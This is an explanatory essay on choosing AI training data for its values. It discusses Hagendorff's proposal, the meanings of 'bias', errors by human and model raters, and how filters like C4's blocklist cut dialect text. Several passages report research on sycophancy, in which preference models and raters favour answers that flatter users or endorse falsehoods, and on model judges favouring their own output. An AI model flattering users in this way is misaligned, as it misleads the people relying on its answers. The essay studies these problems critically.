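# Unintended biases and democratic consensus in choosing AI training data for its values

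## The proposal to choose training data for the values it carries

Value-based data selection means keeping, removing or weighting an artificial intelligence (AI) system's training data according to the values or conduct the data display. A developer might keep recordings of careful drivers and drop those of reckless ones, or prefer civil and truthful writing to abuse and rumour, hoping that the system will behave like the examples. This can introduce unintended biases, including some caused by errors of judgement by the people choosing the data. The developer also decides a question of values for everyone the system will affect, most of whom had no say.

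In *Linking Human And Machine Behavior*, the technology ethicist Thilo Hagendorff (2021) turned the practice into a general programme. He also claimed that a suitably broad group of people could catch the unintended biases and keep the chosen values in line with democratic consensus, meaning broad agreement among the people affected, reached or measured in a way that treats them as equals.

### How training data shape a model

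A machine learning model is a mathematical function F with many adjustable values, called parameters. In supervised learning, the developer supplies pairs of an input X, such as camera footage of a road, and a label Y, the answer the model should give, such as the angle of the steering wheel. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until F(X) is close to Y across the examples. The developer then tests the model on examples that were not used in training. Nobody writes a rule such as "stay two seconds behind the car in front", so if the drivers in the recordings stay one second behind, the model will tend to do the same.

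Examples need not count equally. In general terms, training looks for the parameters that make a weighted sum of errors as small as possible:

w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₙEₙ

Here Eᵢ is the model's error on example i and wᵢ is that example's weight. Equal weights give every recorded example the same influence, a smaller weight reduces an example's influence, and a weight of zero removes the example. Value-based selection is one way of setting the weights. The arithmetic is the same whether a weight reflects good evidence or a prejudice.

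Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or judgements. Some fine-tuning uses example answers that people wrote to show how the model should behave. Some uses preference data, which records which of two or more answers a rater judged better, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer that raters favoured. The rater may be a person or another model. A selector is any person or model whose judgement decides what enters the training data, and every stage involves selectors.

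### The case against data from everybody

Hagendorff objects to training models on as much behavioural data as developers can gather, a practice he labels "n = all", where n is the sample size. The model ends up with something like the average conduct of a whole population, and he thinks this makes it indifferent to moral values. He proposes n = X instead, where X includes only the members of the population who are "most competent, eligible, or morally versed" for the task at hand.

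His main analogy is with medicine, where developers who need labels for X-ray images turn to experts instead of crowds of casual workers because the experts' decisions are the ones worth copying. He suggests doing the same elsewhere. The analogy works better for competence than for virtue, because a later biopsy or the course of the illness can sometimes show that a radiologist was wrong, but no comparable test can show whether one person's online conduct is more mature than another's.

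He then argues that background, education and personality shape how people use digital technology, and that the technology records enough to infer those traits, often with fair accuracy. He concludes that developers can assess the ethical quality of each person's data and train on the better data. He points out that the usual measures of data quality cover errors, gaps and duplicates, but not whether the recorded behaviour was good. He answers the worry that a model needs all the data it can get by arguing that behavioural data are now abundant and that engineers have methods for learning from small sets.

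He discusses five applications: self-driving cars, language generation, search engines, social media and online shopping. An online shop could train its recommendations on data from health-conscious and environmentally conscious customers. A chatbot could learn from writing that has passed through publishers or peer review, because he expects text by lay people to be of lower quality. This is his own expectation, and he offers no measurements to support it. He grants that everyday text makes a chatbot sound more natural.

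### Selecting the safe driver

The car case illustrates the whole method. The objective is safe machine behaviour, by which Hagendorff means safe overtaking, following, emergency stopping, cornering and choice of line. The data are video and other sensor recordings from many hours of driving. Labels are expensive, so some developers get them by recording how drivers steer, accelerate and brake in manual mode or when they disagree with the autopilot. He adds that developers could combine these recordings with customer data and information from data brokers.

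He draws the traits to track from accident research, which he summarises as showing that people who cause crashes tend to be young and male, with high levels of aggressiveness, sensation seeking and impulsivity. They also tend to have lower incomes, poorer mental health, less driving experience and a record of antisocial behaviour. Sensors in the car can add cues such as pedal pressure, following distance, head movement, speaker volume and verbal outbursts. Developers, with help from traffic psychologists, would then exclude or give less weight to data from drivers who look risky. The remaining drivers would "tend to be female" and be experienced, react quickly, keep a proper distance, accelerate modestly and seldom shout.

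Some of these traits are much more closely related to safe driving than others. Following distance is part of driving, and the car should copy it. Sex and income are proxies, measurable features that stand in for the quality the developer wants. Suppose that in an invented group of 1,000 drivers, half men and half women, 25 men and 10 women drive dangerously. Dropping all the men's data lowers the share of dangerous drivers from 3.5 to 2 per cent, but it also discards the data from 475 careful men and keeps the data from the 10 dangerous women. Hagendorff would combine many traits rather than rely on sex alone, which should reduce such errors, but it is hard to see what sex adds once a good direct measure of driving is available.

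Filtering driving data by income is harder still to defend. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters (2026) that any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old one, so crash figures may partly reflect what people can afford to drive. Poorer drivers may also use worse roads or drive home after longer shifts. Filtering by income could then remove footage of streets where a self-driving car needs practice.

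Hagendorff answers doubts about accuracy by arguing that the method works on aggregated data, so misclassified individuals would skew the result only if the tracking failed in an overwhelming number of cases. This is right for random errors, which largely cancel out, but errors from a proxy all bias the result in the same direction. A modest number of them, concentrated on young men or the residents of one district, can skew it even if the tracking is accurate in most cases.

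He also maintains that he is ranking behaviour and traits, not people as such. That distinction is difficult to maintain in the car case, because the developer excludes all of a risky driver's data, including data from careful trips. The method also requires somebody to infer motorists' mental health and income. He acknowledges that such tracking is contested and recommends anonymised data, strong ethical standards and binding law.

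He defends the resulting inequality with an example from hiring. A lifting test for firefighters favours men, but he argues that the imbalance is acceptable because the job requires lifting heavy weights. The fire service in this example tests applicants on lifting rather than selecting them by sex, so the comparison supports a criterion based on braking and following distance but not one based on sex.

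People already judge driving to train cars, but they judge individual incidents rather than drivers. According to Reuters, hundreds of workers in a Utah office label good and bad driving in video from Tesla cars to train the company's driver-assistance software. Five former employees said that clips regularly showed the software speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low-priority problem. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. If these accounts are accurate, people inside one company decided how much speeding matters on public roads, even without a programme for selecting morally versed drivers.

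### Deliberate bias, and what "bias" means

The cognitive scientist Sarah Fabi and Hagendorff made a broader case for skewed data in *Why we need biased AI* (2022). They argued that developers who want ethical behaviour should stop trying to "debias" their data and instead deliberately skew the selection towards desirable features. They wrote that perfect neutrality is out of reach, since mathematical work has shown that reasonable definitions of fairness conflict with one another, and that a claim to neutrality can hide a political position. They want models to reproduce the world as it should be rather than as it is.

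Most work on fairness adjusts the algorithm during training or corrects its output afterwards. Proponents of this proposal think researchers undervalue the option of removing undesirable material from the data before training, though they leave open whether that is better overall.

A reader can easily lose the thread here, because the word "bias" has three separate meanings in their paper.

- In research on fairness, bias means unjust treatment of individuals or groups by an automated decision. Its source may be the data, the algorithm or the way people interact with the system.
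- In the technical study of machine learning, an inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning algorithm. Countless curves pass through any three points on a graph, and an algorithm that assumes a straight line has a way to choose. With no such assumption it could not go beyond its examples at all.
- In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of sound judgement. People look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, for example, or ignore how common something is when they estimate its likelihood. A model's answers can depart from the standard in the same ways.

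Fabi and Hagendorff defend two kinds of deliberate bias. The first is an ethical bias in the training data. The second is a set of human mental shortcuts that engineers would build into algorithms as inductive biases. They argue that simple rules often beat complicated ones when the future differs from the past, and they cite experiments to support this. Simple models did better than more complex ones in a comparison of 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 data series, and a spam filter with two human-like biases outperformed existing algorithms on small, skewed datasets. They support the ethical bias with four scenarios, including the car case again, but no experiment. The forecasting and spam results are not evidence that training a machine on data from considerate people makes it considerate.

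Their three meanings also leave out plain systematic error, as Waters and Honenberger (2024) note in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, yet it treats nobody unjustly and does no reasoning. Waters and Honenberger borrow the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of a bias as a violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. On this view a bias is not bad in itself, so anyone who alleges one should name the standard and explain whether the departure from it is desirable.

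Suppose a developer trains a self-driving car's model only on data from careful drivers. The resulting bias is what the developer wanted when the model guides how the car drives, but it is a dangerous error when the model predicts how other motorists at a junction will behave.

A bias is intended if the selectors chose it, such as the preference for safe drivers, and unintended if it comes with the selection without anyone choosing it. If sex is one of the selection criteria, the surplus of women in the data is intended, whether or not it is justified. But if the women in the sample also drive at different hours, on different roads or in smaller cars, the model will learn more about those conditions and less about others, which is an unintended bias.

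### The coalition of stakeholders

Hagendorff writes that selecting for values is too heavy a responsibility for machine learning practitioners alone. He wants a coalition that combines technical research with the social sciences, psychology, applied ethics for the field in question and standards bodies. The more critical the application, the larger and more inclusive the coalition should be. He claims that developers can use it to track "unintended cognitive biases in the selection" of intended biases and to ensure that the selected values accord with democratic consensus.

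Hagendorff added this claim after the preprint. *Ethical behavior in humans and machines* (Hagendorff, 2020), the preprint, leaves practitioners to decide what counts as good data and does not mention a coalition at the end of its discussion of discrimination. The published version proposes the coalition as a remedy but gives no method for choosing its members, settling their disagreements, recognising cognitive biases or measuring consensus. It cites five works on AI ethics and governance at this point.

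Elsewhere he offers little of substance. He says companies should publish transparency statements that describe and justify their criteria, so that outsiders can examine them, and that moral intuition is a good enough guide, as a first step, outside the difficult cases. He also says most people would agree that autonomous cars should be safe and that social media should not promote extremism. He is probably right about the cars, but such general agreement settles very little. People who all want safe cars can still disagree about whether a car may exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic, or whether a poor driver's data should count for less.

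Some of the agreements he assumes are doubtful even when stated in general terms. He reads the five-factor model, a standard description of personality, as meaning that one end of every scale is better than the other. On this reading more social activity is better than less, and many introverts would disagree.

The coalition's membership is a further weakness. Hagendorff lists its members by profession, and professional knowledge helps in finding errors, but democratic consensus concerns everyone affected. In the car case, that includes pedestrians and the motorists whose data the developer discards. In answering a charge of paternalism, he concedes that the coalition's decisions affect others without their democratic consent. A decision can match public opinion without the public being consulted, but then somebody has to find out what the public thinks.

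The other task, tracking cognitive biases, can be read in two ways. The more natural reading is that the biases are those of the people doing the selecting. A traffic psychologist who remembers a few terrible crashes by young men may overrate youth as a sign of danger and build that mistake into the criterion. The second reading is that the biases are those the model learns from its data. Hagendorff has this in mind when he discusses social media, where a recommendation system trained on hasty clicks perpetuates the biases behind them.

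Errors by selectors and errors in the model call for different checks. A coalition can find the former by examining the selectors' reasoning, records and disagreements, and the latter by testing the model's answers. Selectors with excellent judgement may choose authors who share a common fallacy, and a review of the deliberations alone would miss the resulting error in the model. A selector's mistake may also concern so few examples that the model never reflects it, in which case testing the finished model alone would miss it.

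### From the choice of a value to a trained model

Both kinds of error, and the question of consent, arise at particular steps in development. The steps come in much the same order for cars and chatbots, though developers often go back and repeat one.

1. Somebody chooses a value, such as safety on the road or civility in conversation, and decides who may take part in that choice.
2. Selectors turn the value into a selection criterion, the written or learned rule for keeping, removing or weighting data. Most proxies enter here. A public vote for safety in the first step would not settle whether income belongs in the rule.
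3. People or automated judges apply the criterion to recordings, documents or pairs of answers. Their application can depart from the rule as written, and even a faithful application can remove more than anyone expected.
4. The training procedure fits a model to the data that remain, with the intended and unintended tilts mixed together.
5. Testers examine how the model behaves in cases outside its training data, and try to trace any fault to the data, the criterion or the original choice of value.

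## How the judgement of the people choosing becomes part of the criteria

Naming a value, writing a criterion and rating examples all depend on personal judgement, which can go wrong in ways that psychologists have documented. A judgement can also be sound and still express a value that other people reject. The difference matters because more careful work can correct a mistake but cannot settle a disagreement about values.

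### Telling an error from a value

Suppose two people are told to rate a chatbot's answers to medical questions for accuracy. One prefers the longer answer whether or not it is accurate, which is an error. The other marks down an answer that asks for the patient's name and date of birth, even though those details would make the service more convenient, because she ranks privacy above convenience. No fact about the answers could show that her ranking is wrong.

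A developer can test a rater's judgement by changing only an irrelevant feature of an item. Apart from random variation, a sound rater should give both versions the same rating. For example, the developer could pad the shorter medical answer with harmless repetition until it is the longer one. If the first rater now prefers it, he was responding to length. The second rater's preference should stay the same after the padding and change only when the answer asks for less personal information.

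The test has two limits. Somebody has to decide which features are irrelevant, and that depends on the standard. For example, length has no bearing on accuracy, but it matters to a reader in a hurry. The test also misses consistent mistakes. A rater who believes a medical myth will prefer the answer that repeats it, however long the answer is, and only a check against the facts will expose the error.

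Some ratings reflect neither a rater's values nor a consistent mistake. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often make up answers on the spot when they have no settled view. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of fine-tuning a model on preference data.) In two datasets, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so collecting more of the same ratings would not cancel it out. But dropping inconsistent raters may also exclude people who are torn between two values.

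Even a selector who made no errors would have to make value judgements. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, considers such judgements unavoidable in AI systems that inform important decisions.

### Naming the value

The false consensus effect is people's tendency to assume that others share their views or their group's. A team whose members all dislike swearing might name "civil language" as a value that everybody wants, without asking people who swear affectionately among friends.

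Developers differ from the public in what they value. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed three groups in the United States: 743 people who matched the census on traits such as age, race and income, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. After removing inattentive participants, they analysed answers from 516, 607 and 140 people respectively. Participants chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems, rated the importance of values in settings such as a medical clinic or a film-streaming service, and said which value developers should put first when two conflicted.

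In the public sample, 76 per cent chose safety among their five values, and over 60 per cent chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely to choose safety or performance and more likely to choose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity. On average, they also rated the values as less important in the particular settings. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness. About 52 per cent of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, against 26 per cent of the public sample, and the researchers estimate that this political gap accounts for about 27 per cent of the difference over fairness.

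It was reasonable for the practitioners to care about fairness, but they would be wrong to assume that the public ranked it equally high. The survey did not ask them to guess the public's answers, so it is not direct evidence of false consensus. A developer could easily add that question and compare each selector's guess with the results of a public survey. The practitioner sample was also small and unusual, with 156 of the 175 recruited through an open call on Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at one large technology company. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a later qualitative study, adds that surveys of this kind reveal little about how people reason through ethical dilemmas.

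Hagendorff's proposal is open to the same mistake. He writes that assumptions about the value of traits such as rationality, impulse control and moral development are "seldomly contested". For moral development he draws on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people to reason about moral dilemmas and sorted their answers into stages, from reasoning based on avoiding punishment at the lowest to reasoning based on universal principles of justice at the highest.

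Kohlberg's ranking is the subject of one of the best-known disputes in moral psychology. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that he had built his scale on interviews with boys and men, and that it treated reasoning about care and responsibility for particular people as less mature than reasoning about rights and rules. Other researchers have disputed whether women score lower on the scale, but her objection to the ranking does not depend on their scores.

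Her criticism is partly about an error, which was to study only males and assume that the results describe everyone. It is also about values, because a larger sample would not settle whether justice is a higher form of moral thought than care. A developer who selected "morally mature" writing by Kohlberg's stages might keep an essay on the rights of patients and drop a daughter's account of why she gave up work to nurse her father. The developer would have taken a side in this dispute, perhaps without knowing it existed.

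Selectors may also be poor judges of their own neutrality because of the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias in other people more readily than in oneself. A company might audit its crowdworkers for political slant but never audit the instructions it wrote for them. People may have a similar blind spot when they judge chatbots. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models, which tend to agree with the user, more than other models and rated them as less biased. This is a reason to be cautious about Hagendorff's advice to start from moral intuition, since a biased intuition feels much like a sound one to the person who has it.

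### Writing the criterion

Confirmation bias, the search for evidence that supports what one already believes, can shape the rules for choosing data. Suppose a team shares Hagendorff's expectation that lay people write worse text than professionals. Its members read a few hundred forum posts, find plenty of slang and insults, and write a rule that excludes forums. They have not looked for careful posts that the rule would remove, or for errors in the professional writing that it would keep. The team could test its expectation better by sampling both sources, hiding where each text came from and comparing the texts for accuracy.

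The halo effect occurs when one good quality makes people judge other qualities more favourably. Hagendorff suggests assessing writers by their vocabulary, sentence length and spelling, and by how they delete and retype text. These features may indicate skill in writing, but a selector who admires fluent prose can easily assume that it is also truthful. A criterion that uses polish as a proxy for truth would admit an elegant conspiracy theory and reject a nurse's accurate but badly spelled account of conditions on a ward.

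Anchoring is the tendency for later estimates to stay close to a starting figure. If the first draft of a rule removes every document that scores below 0.5 on a civility scale, colleagues may argue about 0.45 and 0.55 without considering 0.2. Asking each of them to propose a threshold before they see the draft would reduce this effect.

Even a carefully worded criterion for an attractive value can reward something else. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied rubrics, the written marking instructions that an automated judge follows. They searched a list of 3,602 values and found 20 that might lead such a judge to reward inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small language model using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed selected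 values. After 1,000 training steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that suppressed them.

This is a modest effect in a single model, and the researchers deliberately picked values that were likely to cause trouble. Values they sampled at random had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment suggests how the problem could arise without bad intentions. If somebody asks for support, the judge may mark down an answer that corrects the user.

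### Rating examples

People who apply the same criterion can still disagree, and their attitudes partly predict how. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of raters in the United States. In the first, 641 people each rated the same 15 social media posts, and in the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including those on free speech, tradition and race.

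The clearest results were for posts hostile to Black people. In the first study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. Raters who thought hate speech was harmful rated the same posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53.

The results were much weaker for harmless posts in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans. Scores on the racist-beliefs scale correlated at only 0.09 with ratings of these posts as racist, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. In the second study, where some of the dialect posts also contained vulgar words, conservative raters judged them more offensive and more racist than others did.

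Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh free speech against harm, but some may be error. The racist-beliefs scale includes denying that racial inequality exists, which is a claim about facts. A rater also errs by calling a remark toxic because of its dialect when the instructions ask about its meaning. A developer could test for this by showing raters the same remark in two dialects and comparing their answers. Sap and colleagues compared ratings of separate posts, so their results do not isolate the effect of dialect in this way.

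The raters' perspective becomes part of the dataset. For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries re-rate 300 items from a dataset about socially acceptable behaviour and 300 from one about hate speech, over more than a year. On average, women rated one item, "telling a woman what to do", as bad, while men rated it as okay. The researchers then correlated each group's average ratings with the original labels.

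The social acceptability dataset's labels had a correlation of 0.76 with the judgements of people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, and 0.54 with those of people from countries the researchers label African Islamic. Both datasets' labels agreed closely with the judgements of people similar to their original raters. The hate speech dataset's original raters, for example, were mostly young, white, British women who spoke English as their first language.

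The size of the gap between countries may partly reflect how many ratings each group supplied. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings of the 300 acceptability items, about 28 per item, while those from African Islamic countries supplied 316, about one per item. An average of 28 ratings contains much less random noise than a single rating, so it will tend to correlate better with any sensible set of labels. The number of ratings cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because only 140 ratings from people in Baltic countries produced a correlation of 0.73.

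Other distortions depend more on how an answer is presented than on what it claims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired or struggle to evaluate the content may assume that longer answers are better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the rater's choice. This resembles anchoring. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the working conditions of paid raters may also distort their choices.

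Flattery is perhaps the most studied case. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of preference data. They used a language model to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted this formula to the human choices:

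P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature than answer B, −1 if it has less and 0 otherwise. Each α measures how strongly that feature predicts the raters' choice, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature had a large effect, and the biggest changed the probability by about 6 per cent.

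This result alone does not show that raters like flattery, because users are often right and a good answer should then agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They calculated a gap, which is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The table gives their results for three datasets, the first of which Sharma and colleagues also used.

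| Dataset | Who rated the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining themselves as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users voting on an open platform | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the HH-RLHF dataset, much of the apparent preference for flattery seems to be a reasonable preference for agreeing with people who are right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when it was unwarranted. In such cases, raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreeable answers. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the type of rater may not fully explain the contrast.

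Sharma and colleagues also tested how crowdworkers judge factual errors, using 266 common misconceptions. The crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that agreed convincingly. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so those who chose the agreeable answer were probably persuaded by a good argument for a false claim, not flattered. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each false answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

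### When the rater is a model

Developers often use models as raters because people are slow and expensive. One kind, a preference model, is trained on earlier judgements to score new answers. Sharma and colleagues tested the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2, an early chatbot, on the same misconceptions. It scored the agreeable falsehood above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the truthful answer included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

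These errors matter when a judge selects data. The researchers had another model write 4,096 answers to each misconception, prompting it to agree with the user, and used the preference model to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the picks were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have picked sycophantic answers about 25 per cent of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer. The preference model chose better when its input explicitly asked for truthful answers, but it still did much worse than the ideal judge.

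Model judges have other biases that resemble those of human raters. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists preferences based on an answer's position, length and sentiment, and a tendency to follow the majority. Models also tend to prefer their own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found this self-preference in all of them, although it was relatively weak in OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also found signs that related models favour each other. Among models based on Alibaba's Qwen, nine of the 12 scores for bias towards related models were positive. A second judge from the same family may therefore be a poor check on the first.

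A model that ranks its own answer first may be right to do so. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, deals with this by holding the answer fixed and comparing judges:

D = average rank from outside judges − rank from the model's own judge

Rank 1 is best. If outside judges place an answer third on average and the model that wrote it places it first, D is 2, which indicates self-preference. If everyone places it first, D is zero. The measure cannot detect a preference that all the judges share, such as preferring long answers.

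Self-preference could be a particular problem if a developer uses one model to choose the training data for the next. The selection would tend to favour text in the first model's style, even if style was not one of the criteria.

A model's scores are not neutral either. Sap and colleagues examined Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity. On posts hostile to Black people, its scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers called the analysis a pilot study.

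### What diverse panels and blind re-rating correct

A diverse panel is a good way to counter false consensus, because people who don't share an assumption are more likely to notice it. But different professions may not be enough, because a psychologist, an engineer and an ethicist can have similar education and politics. Jakesch and colleagues found that politics predicted views on fairness.

Panels also reduce random mistakes. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But panels can make errors more frequent when most raters are prone to the same one. If a persuasive falsehood lowers each rater's accuracy to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 32 per cent of the time, and adding more raters would make the result worse. A panel facing hard factual questions therefore needs experts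 or the means to check facts.

When panel members disagree about values, a vote or an average can hide the disagreement. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, each post had two white conservative raters, two white liberal raters and two Black raters. A simple majority could overrule both Black raters on whether a post was racist towards Black people. Santy and colleagues warn against averaging the ratings and recommend publishing each one, so that later users can see who disagreed. The developer still has to choose a rule for combining the ratings before using them to select training data.

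In blind re-rating, new raters judge the same items without seeing the earlier scores or the source. This can correct for anchoring on a colleague's score and for favouring a famous publisher. Putting the answers in random order prevents a preference for the first one from always helping the same source. Fluency, length and dialect are harder to hide because they are part of the text. A developer can sometimes test how they affect ratings by rewriting the text, but this may also change its meaning.

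Hiding the source can also remove information that raters need. Some slurs are hostile when outsiders use them but friendly among members of the group that has reclaimed them. Sap and colleagues found that conservative raters judged dialect posts containing one such word to be considerably more racist than other raters did. Raters who know nothing about the speaker have to guess which meaning is intended, and their guesses may depend on the attitudes that blind re-rating was meant to keep out.

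## How a filter removes or favours more than was intended

People can rate a few thousand examples by hand, but a pretraining corpus may contain hundreds of millions of documents. Developers therefore turn the criterion into a filter, a program that keeps or removes each document. Most of the filters discussed here work on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It contains many kinds of useful writing, along with pornography, hate speech and many copies of the same privacy policy.

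### Word lists, classifiers and scores from language models

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words that disqualify any document containing them. The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4's blocklist was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggested completions. A blocklist takes little computing power and anyone can read it, but it ignores context. The C4 list includes the word "sex", so it removes a leaflet on sex education as well as pornography.

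A trained classifier is a model that learns to distinguish two sets of examples and then scores new documents. For a toxicity classifier, the sets might be comments that raters called toxic and comments they called harmless, so the scores reflect the raters' attitudes. For a quality classifier, one set is a reference collection such as Wikipedia or published books, and the other is ordinary web text. The developer then keeps documents that score above a threshold, or keeps high-scoring documents more often than low-scoring ones. Any feature that differs between the two sets can affect the score, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

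Developers also ask large language models to score documents. The prompt is easy to read and change, but the scores can reflect the model's own biases, such as a preference for length. Scoring billions of pages this way is also expensive, so some developers have the large model score a sample and train a small classifier to imitate it. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter, which was used to create FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The corpus's developers used Meta's Llama 3 to grade pages for educational content and trained a smaller model on the grades.

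Outsiders can seldom examine the filters behind commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filtering in general terms, if at all. They found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others. The evidence therefore comes mostly from open corpora and from researchers' copies of published filters.

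### What filtering does to a group's share

A group's retention rate is the share of its documents that survives a filter. Suppose a corpus has N documents and group g supplies a share s of them, which is N × s documents. If the group's retention rate is r, then N × s × r of its documents survive. If the overall retention rate is R, the whole corpus shrinks to N × R documents. Dividing one by the other gives the group's new share:

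s′ = s × r / R

A filter lowers a group's share of the training data whenever it keeps a smaller fraction of that group's text than of the text overall. A filter that removes half of every group's text leaves the shares unchanged, though a small group may then have too little text for a model to learn much from.

In an invented corpus, group A has 9,000 documents and group B has 1,000, and 10 per cent of each group's documents are harmful. A filter removes 90 per cent of each group's harmful documents. It also wrongly removes 5 per cent of A's harmless documents and 25 per cent of B's.

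| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents before | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents before | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Harmful documents kept | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless documents kept | 7,695 | 675 | 8,370 |
| All documents kept | 7,785 | 685 | 8,470 |
| Retention rate | 86.5% | 68.5% | 84.7% |

Harmful text falls from 10 per cent of the corpus to 100/8,470, or 1.2 per cent, so the filter meets its aim. But B's share also falls, from 10 per cent to 10 × 0.685/0.847, or 8.1 per cent. A developer who measured only harmful text would call the filter a success and miss the fall in B's share.

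The filter removes 315 documents from B, of which 225 (71 per cent) are harmless. Of the documents it removes from A, 33 per cent are harmless.

These proportions depend heavily on how common harmful documents are. When they are rare, even a filter that catches nearly all of them can remove mostly harmless text. If only 1 per cent of each group's documents were harmful, the same filter would remove 90 harmful documents and 693 harmless ones, so 88.5 per cent of its removals would be mistakes.

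A low retention rate does not by itself show that a filter makes more mistakes with one group. Let h be the harmful share of a group's text, t the share of harmful text that the filter removes, and f the share of harmless text it removes. Then:

r = 1 − h × t − (1 − h) × f

In the example, B's retention rate is 68.5 per cent because f is high. The rate would be almost the same, 69.5 per cent, if 30 per cent of B's text were harmful and the filter wrongly removed only 5 per cent of the rest, as it does for A. Somebody has to read a sample of the removed text to tell these cases apart.

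### The C4 blocklist

Dodge and colleagues compared versions of the C4 corpus with and without its blocklist. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8 per cent. They estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets, the tweets' locations and US census data. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the documents that the model classed as African American English and 32 per cent of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those it classed as White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. White-aligned documents made up 97.8 per cent of the remaining corpus, which is why the overall removal rate looks low.

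Deas and colleagues later counted African American English documents in the same two versions of the corpus, using the same dialect model, and found 447,032 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. That is a retention rate of 62.8 per cent, somewhat higher than the 58 per cent implied by the earlier study. The overall rate was 92.4 per cent, so the formula gives:

0.113% × 0.628 / 0.924 = 0.077%

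The group's share of the corpus was tiny to begin with and fell by about a third.

The dialect labels are less reliable than these figures suggest. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check a sample of the C4 documents that the model had classed as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7 per cent of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50 to 60 per cent, but in only 23 per cent of those to which it gave more than 90 per cent. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42 per cent is therefore the removal rate for text that one model classed as African American English. Pages of rap titles may contain a lot of swear words, which could have inflated the rate.

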